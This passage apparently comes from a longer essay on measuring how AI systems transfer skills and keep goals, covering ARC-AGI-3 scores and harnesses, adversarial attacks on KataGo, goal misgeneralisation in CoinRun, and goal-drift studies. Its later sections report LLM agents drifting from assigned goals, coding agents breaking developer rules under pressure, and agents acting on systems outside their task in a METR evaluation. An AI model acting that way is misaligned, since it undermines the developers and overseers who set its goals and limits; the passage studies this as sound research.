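To test for transfer, researchers keep some levels, games or whole domains out of training and use them only for the final score. In a new level, a maze has a different layout, but the rules, controls and goal stay the same. A new game changes the rules and the goal, though the screen and controls may be familiar. A new domain changes all of these, as when a program that has only browsed the web has to repair software by typing commands.

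Researchers also decide how much a system may learn during the test. Under the strictest rule, it gets one attempt and no practice. Under a looser rule, it can try several times and remember what happened, but its weights stay fixed. The loosest rule allows training on the new environment. AlphaZero would pass only under the loosest rule, because it needs a separately trained network for each game.

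The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a program's training score and its test score. Suppose one program solves 95 per cent of its training mazes and 60 per cent of new ones, while another solves 50 per cent of each. The second has no gap, but the first is better in unfamiliar mazes. A program that wanders at random also has no gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the test score.

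Keeping the test environments secret doesn't guarantee that they are unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that maintains Chollet's ARC puzzles, describes how developers could prepare a model for puzzles they haven't seen. They could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, check its solutions, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until millions of examples covered nearly every kind of puzzle. The secret puzzles would then be new only in detail. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its first two sets of puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the puzzles. That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show that Google trained the model on imitations.

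### How to combine the scores

Suppose two systems each take tests in four domains. One scores 95, 95, 5 and 5, and the other scores 50 in all four. Their ordinary (arithmetic) averages are both 50. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, separates them:

(95 × 95 × 5 × 5)^(1/4) ≈ 21.8, but (50 × 50 × 50 × 50)^(1/4) = 50.

The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, is harsher still and gives the uneven system 9.5.

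Zhu's objective for a generalist agent is an arithmetic average, so excellent results in some environments can make up for failure in others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a similar method. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reading and writing, mathematics, vision and memory, each worth up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in total, despite getting zero for storing long-term memories.

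Fares Fourati objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that a serious weakness in one area should count for more than this. Fourati uses the generalised mean,

M_p = ( (1/n) Σ s_i^p )^(1/p),

where the s_i are the n scores and p sets how far a high score can compensate for a low one. The arithmetic mean is p = 1, the harmonic mean is p = −1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M_p over this whole range instead of choosing one value, and GPT-5's score falls to 24 per cent.

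The best choice depends on whether the abilities have to work together. A client who only wants a translation loses nothing if the translator can't play chess. But a system that manages a long project will fail if it lacks either memory or reasoning. Fourati's objection is convincing for the second kind of case.

However, means that give low scores extra weight can change too much when a score near zero changes slightly. Scores of 95, 95, 95 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0. If the last score rose to 1, which could easily happen by luck, the mean would be 30.4.

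No formula can determine what counts as a separate domain. Suppose a chess engine scores 90 in ordinary chess and in each of nine variants, but 0 in cooking, accounting and driving. Its average over the 13 domains is about 69. If we treat all the chess games as one domain, the average drops to 22.5.

### Games as tests of transfer

In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, the organisers gave each program the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play, so its developers couldn't prepare for that game. From 2007, the winning programs often chose moves by simulating many continuations to the end of the game. These programs showed that one system could play many games reasonably well, but only when given the rules and the goal in a form it could read.

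Marc Bellemare and colleagues did not give programs the rules in the Arcade Learning Environment (2013), a collection of Atari video games. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others. But the programs learned each test game by practising it, so the results show whether the methods work on new games, not whether a trained program does. DeepMind's deep Q-network (2015) reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score in 29 of 49 games with a single design, but DeepMind also trained a new network for each game.

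In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on a limited number of levels of one game and tested them on other levels of the same game. Agents trained on only a few hundred levels often did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had seen, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap. An agent can therefore look competent at a game when it has mostly learned particular levels.

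DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals as well as the layouts. Its agents trained on about 700,000 games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, with a description of the goal each time. They made some progress on nearly all the held-out games that people could solve, including hide and seek. The researchers compared agents by percentiles of their scores across tasks, so that high scores on a few games couldn't mask failure at others. In 2023, DeepMind introduced an "adaptive agent" that kept its weights fixed but remembered its earlier attempts. On new tasks in the same kind of world, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as people did.

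SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial video games. It builds on a Gemini language model, sees only the screen, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind held out whole games from training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It reported that SIMA 2 followed instructions in these games better than the first SIMA and came much closer to human performance overall. This is wider transfer than XLand's, since different studios made the games for human players. But a person still told SIMA 2 what to do, and Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft.

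### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

Competence can also fail to carry over within a single game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

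Researchers trained an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo, mainly by letting it form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then surrounding the ring. KataGo apparently didn't detect the threat to the ring until it was too late to save it. The same method worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong human amateur learned to use it without a computer's help. Some of the same researchers later tested three kinds of defence, including training on such attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended version.

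The rules and the goal stayed the same in these games, but the positions were unusual. Competent players hardly ever allow them, so KataGo's training had included few or none. A test on positions drawn at random from expert games would almost certainly have missed the weakness. Wang and colleagues found it because they searched for KataGo's worst case, while most transfer tests measure a system's average performance. A system can have a high average across unfamiliar environments and still fail seriously in some of them, especially if an opponent can choose the environment.

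### Unfamiliar games without stated goals

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Players start without being given the rules or the objective. Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a square, and must work out by experiment what these actions do and what ends a level. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games rely only on basic shared knowledge, so they avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go".

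Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve as demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for a competition. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practising the public games would help less.

To judge whether two games were different enough, the designers also asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions took 200 lines each and a single 200-line program could solve both games, the games were probably too similar. This is a sensible way to count environments. Ordinary chess and chess without castling would almost certainly count as one game, since a single engine could play both with a small change to its rules.

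The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level. A system that takes 100 actions when the person needs 10 earns 1 per cent. A system that uses fewer actions than the person can earn at most 115 per cent on a level, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a game with five levels. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished.

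Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions for each of five levels. One system finishes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions but fails the last. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 16.7 per cent.

Another system finishes only the first three, in 10 actions each, and scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent. It solves less of the game but wastes fewer actions. A low score can therefore mean that a system got stuck or that it used more actions than it needed.

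A score of 100 per cent represents a higher standard than the average visitor to the testing centre would meet. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. The foundation also excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort. It says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level.

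### From below 1 per cent to almost 100

The best models at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so their order means very little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader at release, with 0.37 per cent. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent and Gemini second with 0.40. Between the two versions, the foundation changed its human baseline and began to give extra credit for beating it.

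Scores then rose quickly on the semi-private games:

| Model | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentator's newsletter, and the Opus 5 result comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last score, from September 2026, comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

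A system could score 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, since (1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63, or by matching the baseline but leaving many of the later levels unfinished. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan. That resembles the world model that proponents of the third view look for, although the written rules alone don't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves.

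OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra surpassed the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". R&D World reported that this figure covers the levels Astra completed in a run with the second harness. On those levels, Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer moves than the baseline.

The benchmark counts moves but not the thinking between them. Astra needs few moves to master a new game, but its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of 55 games. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so they cost roughly $20 or less per game.

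### What the harness contributed

At release, the foundation refused to use a special harness for official scores and gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It argued that a general system shouldn't need help designed for a particular test, and its experiments supported this. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. In another public game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The Duke researchers had worked with only three of the public games, so much of the apparent competence came from their choices and didn't transfer.

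ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an extreme example, the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which contains as much human knowledge of the games as its makers could put in. It scored 95.3 per cent on the public games, while OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that the foundation adapted for the games and gave memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2 per cent.

Other harnesses contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a run of GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that OpenAI offers to all developers. One let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the official harness had discarded it after every action. The other was compaction, which summarises old material when a conversation grows too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels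 of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

ARC Prize co-founder Chollet accepted the distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every user. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models makes comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

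The available scores roughly separate the effects of the model and the harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, although both the model and the harness differed. With the same harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra's harness added 37 more. Sol's 38.3 is less comparable because OpenAI produced it on the easier public games. OpenAI calls that improvement a tripling, which implies that Sol started at about 13 on those games and gained about 25 points. Even so, Astra did far better than Sol with similar help and on harder games, so the harness can't explain most of the improvement between models.

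Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score on the standard harness from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. On the adapter, its score stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at every setting from medium upwards. Astra seems to have been able to solve nearly all the games when it could keep its own reasoning, and extra effort partly made up for losing that reasoning.

Whether the adapter is fair depends on what counts as part of the agent. A person who plays one of these games doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, and nobody would count her memory as outside help. If the agent is the whole system a customer can use, the adapter gives the better measure, but the standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions. Neither version gives Astra information about how any particular game works.

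How the games are presented to a model may also matter. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games for testing discovery, includes an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The researchers couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, didn't apply the same efficiency standard and used easy public games. Still, the result suggests that some of the early failures came from difficulty reading the grids rather than discovering the rules.

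The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write programs to extract and transform information from its history, which may have made the grids easier to read, so the two findings are compatible.

Harness builders have since claimed similar results with other models. Strands Agents reports that its general agent loop, with basic tools for searching and editing files, let Claude Opus 5 solve all the levels without a screenshot. It also reports a score of 100 per cent for a harness from NVIDIA. These are a vendor's own claims, and outside developers normally have access only to the public games. *VISTA* (2026), a visual harness from October, also tests Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Since developers can study those games, high scores on them are weaker evidence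 of transfer than Astra's results on the semi-private set.

### The same agents in different kinds of work

All 135 games share a grid and a few controls, so they test transfer within one family of environments. Testing transfer across different kinds of work is difficult because most benchmarks are built for a particular kind of agent. *Ready For General Agents?*, an essay on this problem, points out that a customer-service test requires an agent to send messages, while a web-browsing test requires it to click on a page. An agent may fail only because nobody has connected it to the test properly.

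*General Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 study, addresses this question with software that translates between agents and benchmarks. The version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tests every combination of five agent designs, three language models and six benchmarks, 90 in all. The designs differ in how the model acts, for example by writing code, typing commands or calling prepared tools. The benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service, research and personal assistance.

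The agents achieved meaningful results in every domain without being adjusted for any of them. They matched or beat the best published scores from specialised agents on more than half of the benchmarks. The choice of model explained 85 times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of agent design, though changing the design could change a single model's score by up to 11 percentage points.

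The version for another conference, ICML, tests five models instead of three, for 150 combinations. Agent design makes a difference of at most 12 points, and model choice still matters most. The two models with publicly available weights consistently collapsed on certain benchmarks or agent designs, a pattern the paper calls "generality sinks", but the three closed models didn't. An average over the combinations could easily hide such a collapse, as in the example with scores of 95 and 5.

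The 85-fold figure depends on which models and designs the researchers chose. If all the models had been equally strong, the designs would have accounted for more of the variation. But the finding fits other comparisons. According to *Ready For General Agents?*, a specialised software agent with 4,161 lines of code solved 67 per cent of a set of programming problems. A general agent with 131 lines solved 65 per cent using the same model, at less than a sixth of the cost.

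The essay's other example is less convincing because it compares two systems that used different models. A 358-line general agent scored 44 per cent on scientific tasks at $0.31 each, while a much larger specialised system scored 53 per cent at $3.40 each. The general agent ran on GPT-5, which may account for much of its performance.

These results suggest that breadth comes mostly from the model, as long as the harness provides what the model needs. A simple loop with memory and tools is often enough. Without memory, as in the early ARC-AGI-3 tests, even a broadly capable model can look narrow.

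### When a new game is no longer unfamiliar

A model can also score higher because it was trained on a test's format, and comparing harnesses would not reveal this. Developers could train it on thousands of grid games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the private games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from its official results, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

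Opus 5 is a possible example, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The foundation credited its higher score to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't establish what Anthropic did, and results on individual games are limited evidence.

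The same doubt applies to Astra. Its scores on the semi-private games show that it had not merely memorised the public ones. They are strong evidence that it can master new games of this type, but weaker evidence about domains with different observations and actions. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and that its co-founder Mike Knoop said they lacked the evidence. Testers could reduce the doubt by changing the format as well as the games, so that preparing for one kind of grid gave little advantage.

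### Success at many goals

In ARC-AGI-3, the player must infer a goal that already exists. The designers chose a win condition for each level, and the official prompt gives the model the goal of winning, but nobody tells the player what ends a level. For that reason, the designers list goal-setting among the abilities they test. In Zhu's framework, the agent is given the task and has to discover only the environment.

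A system that succeeds in 55 such games has shown competence at 55 sets of win conditions. Even if these are described as the single goal of winning, what counts as winning changes with each game, much as a builder who completes whatever each client orders may have no preference about what gets built. Suppose one system pursues only each game's objective, while another also wants to collect red squares. If collecting them never takes extra moves, both systems get the same score. As with the chess program's two possible goals, a tester could tell the systems apart only in games where collecting red squares conflicted with winning.

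## Whether the same goal is kept when the setting changes

A system that does badly in a new setting may have lost its skill, or it may be using its skill to pursue a different goal. A system can stay competent when the setting changes (*capability robustness*) without keeping the same goal (*goal robustness*), or keep the goal without staying competent.

Suppose engineers train a robot to deliver parcels to the red door, and in every training building the red door is the last one in the corridor. They then send it to a building where the red door is in the middle.

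| | Goal kept | Goal not kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Still competent** | It takes the parcel to the red door | It goes straight past the red door and leaves the parcel at the last one |
| **No longer competent** | It turns towards the red door but gets stuck on the carpet | It drives in circles |

In the bottom row, the goal is hard to infer from behaviour. The robot on the carpet faces the right way, which suggests it has kept its goal, but a robot driving in circles might have the same goal and be unable to steer. An observer can therefore test goal robustness only when the system keeps some of its competence.

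The robot that goes to the last door may never have aimed for the red one, since both goals led to the same door in training. If it was always heading for the end of the corridor, it has kept its goal, and the engineers were wrong about what that goal was. Researchers usually measure goal robustness against the goal that the developers intended or assigned, which may not be the one the system had.

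### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

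They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and define it formally by two conditions. The agent's reward in the new setting must be low, and its path must be more probable under Orseau and colleagues' mixture of goals than under their mixture of mechanical rules. The second condition excludes agents that have become incompetent.

The agent's success rate makes the problem look much smaller than it is, because an agent heading for the end of the level will often collect the coin without trying to. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done 3.63 points better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

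The agent could have run to the end because it had learned to move right, or because it had learned to find the wall beside which the coin had always stood. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured moving right. They also found that the part of the network that chooses moves had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that estimates future reward, so describing this agent as having a single goal is a simplification.

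More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But a little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where cheese could appear in a maze game, starting from the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

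Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to say what keeping the same goal means. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the goal was to reach lines or to reach yellow things, and the training was consistent with both.

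In another experiment, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, treating key collection as a goal in itself even though it only delayed the reward.

Similarly, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids sometimes fetched a key that opened nothing. In another version of the test, they placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4 per cent against 75.5).

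### Goal drift in language-model agents

People usually give a language model its goal in words, but the model can act on a different goal even when the right one is in its prompt. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a temporary subgoal takes over. For example, an agent that checks answers for a team may insist on absolute certainty and stop the team from ever finishing.

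Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, to give the model one of two goals, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal. The researchers then added pressure towards the other goal, such as news of more successful competitors or emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly instructed the model to change goals.

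They compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in the right stocks in the baseline, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that invests 80 per cent in the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. The baseline is also a rough check on capability, because it shows what the agent does when nothing competes with its goal.

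The four models, all from 2024, drifted both when told to pursue profits and when told to reduce emissions. With a plain statement of the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The models drifted most under pressure that appealed to their training to be helpful, harmless and honest. Some of the drift may therefore have come from values the models already had, rather than from losing track of the instructions.

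In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The researchers also measured *drift through inaction*, the share of the final portfolio still in stocks bought for the temporary goal, minus the baseline share. A share of 30 per cent with a baseline of 5 per cent would give a score of 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Drift through inaction was generally larger, because agents bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

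The agents seem to have drifted by imitating their own past behaviour, and the length of the text alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message repeating a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. The researchers consider this evidence for imitation only suggestive. If imitation is the cause, "drift" is partly a misleading name, since an agent that repeats its past behaviour hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal.

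### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

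Several of the other models identified the right goal but pursued it badly. In the longest version with a temporary goal, they put new money into profitable stocks and kept the old environmental ones. Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour, at least for GPT-5 mini in the simpler test. It made the same kind of mistake there until it was told explicitly that the budget included the stocks it already held, after which it followed the goal perfectly.

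In another experiment, the researchers edited the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from profits to emissions. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. Because a model can fail by keeping its old goal, researchers have to specify whether a test measures persistence or obedience.

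Menon and colleagues also tried a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to go by medical need instead. Its drift score was the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the largest number possible. For example, a queue of uninsured, insured, uninsured, insured has three wrong pairs out of a possible four, so it scores 0.75. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen still drifted noticeably. The same model can therefore follow its instructions in one setting and drift from them in another. The researchers suspect that the hospital task was easier, but the models may also have given different weight to the values at stake.

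Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied how such values influence coding agents. They gave the agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as a rule to write passwords into the code for convenience. Each run had 12 tasks, and in some runs the code included comments with arguments against the rule.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule increasingly often when the comments appealed to security, but hardly ever broke a rule that protected security. When told to skip repeated security checks for speed, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes gave up a rule that protected privacy when it was under pressure.

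Not all these violations show a preference. GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke the convenience rule without any pressure, but a second language model that checked for deliberate violations found none in those cases, so the agents may just have failed to follow the rule. The strongest comments also looked like orders from the company's legal department, and an employee who obeyed such an order wouldn't necessarily have changed her goals.

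### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system is competently pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far this is true by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its average squared error of 9 is all variance. One that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up about 31 per cent (4/13) of its error. The researchers call this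 share *error-incoherence*. They adapted the calculation to multiple-choice questions and to programming tasks, where they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

In every model and task that the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper measured, the share of error due to inconsistency rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, although they were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that the questions themselves could still be responsible, because a long argument can make more of the wrong answers seem plausible than a short one can. The correlation would still hold, but it may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

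In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The inconsistent share of those errors fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

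The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent rather than reflect a stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure is a poor indicator of how coherently a system pursues goals. A nearly perfect system could pursue its goal very effectively and still have an enormous inconsistent share of error, because its few remaining errors were random. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another defended the paper's main point, that random errors are at least unlikely to add up to the same unwanted outcome every time.

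Consistent errors don't prove that a system has another goal. The CoinRun agent consistently runs past the coin because it is pursuing a different goal, but a child who always forgets to carry the one when adding also makes consistent errors, and she isn't trying to get wrong answers. Likewise, the smaller networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the procedure.

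The larger limitation is that the calculation repeats a single task, while attributing one stable goal to a system requires comparing its choices across settings. A system that always collected coins in one game and always collected keys in another would be perfectly consistent in each, but the two games together would not be evidence of a single goal.

### A test across domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had acted on systems outside their assigned task. This doesn't show that the agents had a goal that would outlast the evaluation. They could have been pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means, or a temporary goal that arose from the situation.

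To find out whether an agent has a lasting goal, a tester would need to follow one goal through several domains. An agent's actions in a domain can't show which of two goals it has if both would lead to the same actions there, so each domain must also include a rival goal that would lead to different actions. The tester must also check separately that the agent is able to pursue the goal in each domain.

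Suppose a tester tells an agent to spend as little of a client's money as possible. In every domain, the cheapest option is slow and a more expensive one is fast, so saving money conflicts with finishing quickly. The tester first asks the agent to find the cheapest option when all of them are equally fast, which measures its ability. These invented results show how she could interpret the outcome:

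| Domain | Finds the cheapest option when speed is equal | Chooses it when it is slow | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 95% | 93% | Goal kept |
| Ordering building materials | 92% | 90% | Goal kept |
| Setting up a website | 94% | 35% | Able to save money but often doesn't |
| Choosing an insurance policy | 40% | 38% | Too little ability to tell |

To check the website result further, the tester should repeat each choice many times and record what the agent chooses when it doesn't choose the cheap option. If it nearly always chooses the fast one, speed is a plausible rival goal. If its choices are scattered among options that are neither cheap nor fast, inconsistent error is a better explanation.

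The evaluator must also avoid recreating the CoinRun problem. If the cheapest option always comes first in the list, an agent that always picks the first option will appear to be saving money in every domain. Varying the order, wording and amount of text would remove such shortcuts, and using several rival goals would make it less likely that another goal fits all the results.

Consistent choices in a few domains aren't enough to show that an agent has kept the same goal. If an agent had unrelated goals in three domains and was equally likely to favour the cheap or the fast option in each, it would favour the same option in all three a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With eight domains, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Similar domains provide weaker evidence, because the same habit could produce the same choice in all of them.

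This version tests whether an agent keeps an assigned goal in every domain. To test whether it also keeps a goal learned in training, researchers would have to reward it for saving money in one domain, then observe it in the others without giving it instructions about money. Agents that follow instructions perfectly could still differ on this second test.

Menon and colleagues come close to the first version because they tested the same models as investors and as hospital administrators. But the goals differed between the two settings, so the study compares how well models resist pressure and doesn't test whether one goal carries over. Saebo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini drifted towards security in both a login codebase and a payments codebase, although it broke different rules in each. This is a more direct hint that a value persists across tasks, but both tasks were programming,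 and both codebases included comments in favour of security.

Everitt and colleagues have the best separate check on capability, but all their tasks used the same world of blocks, and none deliberately included a rival goal. Arghal and colleagues used a useless key as a rival goal, which works well, but they tested only one model in one domain. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the intended goal from its substitutes most clearly, but they trained separate agents for each game, so they could not test whether an agent keeps its goal from one game to another.
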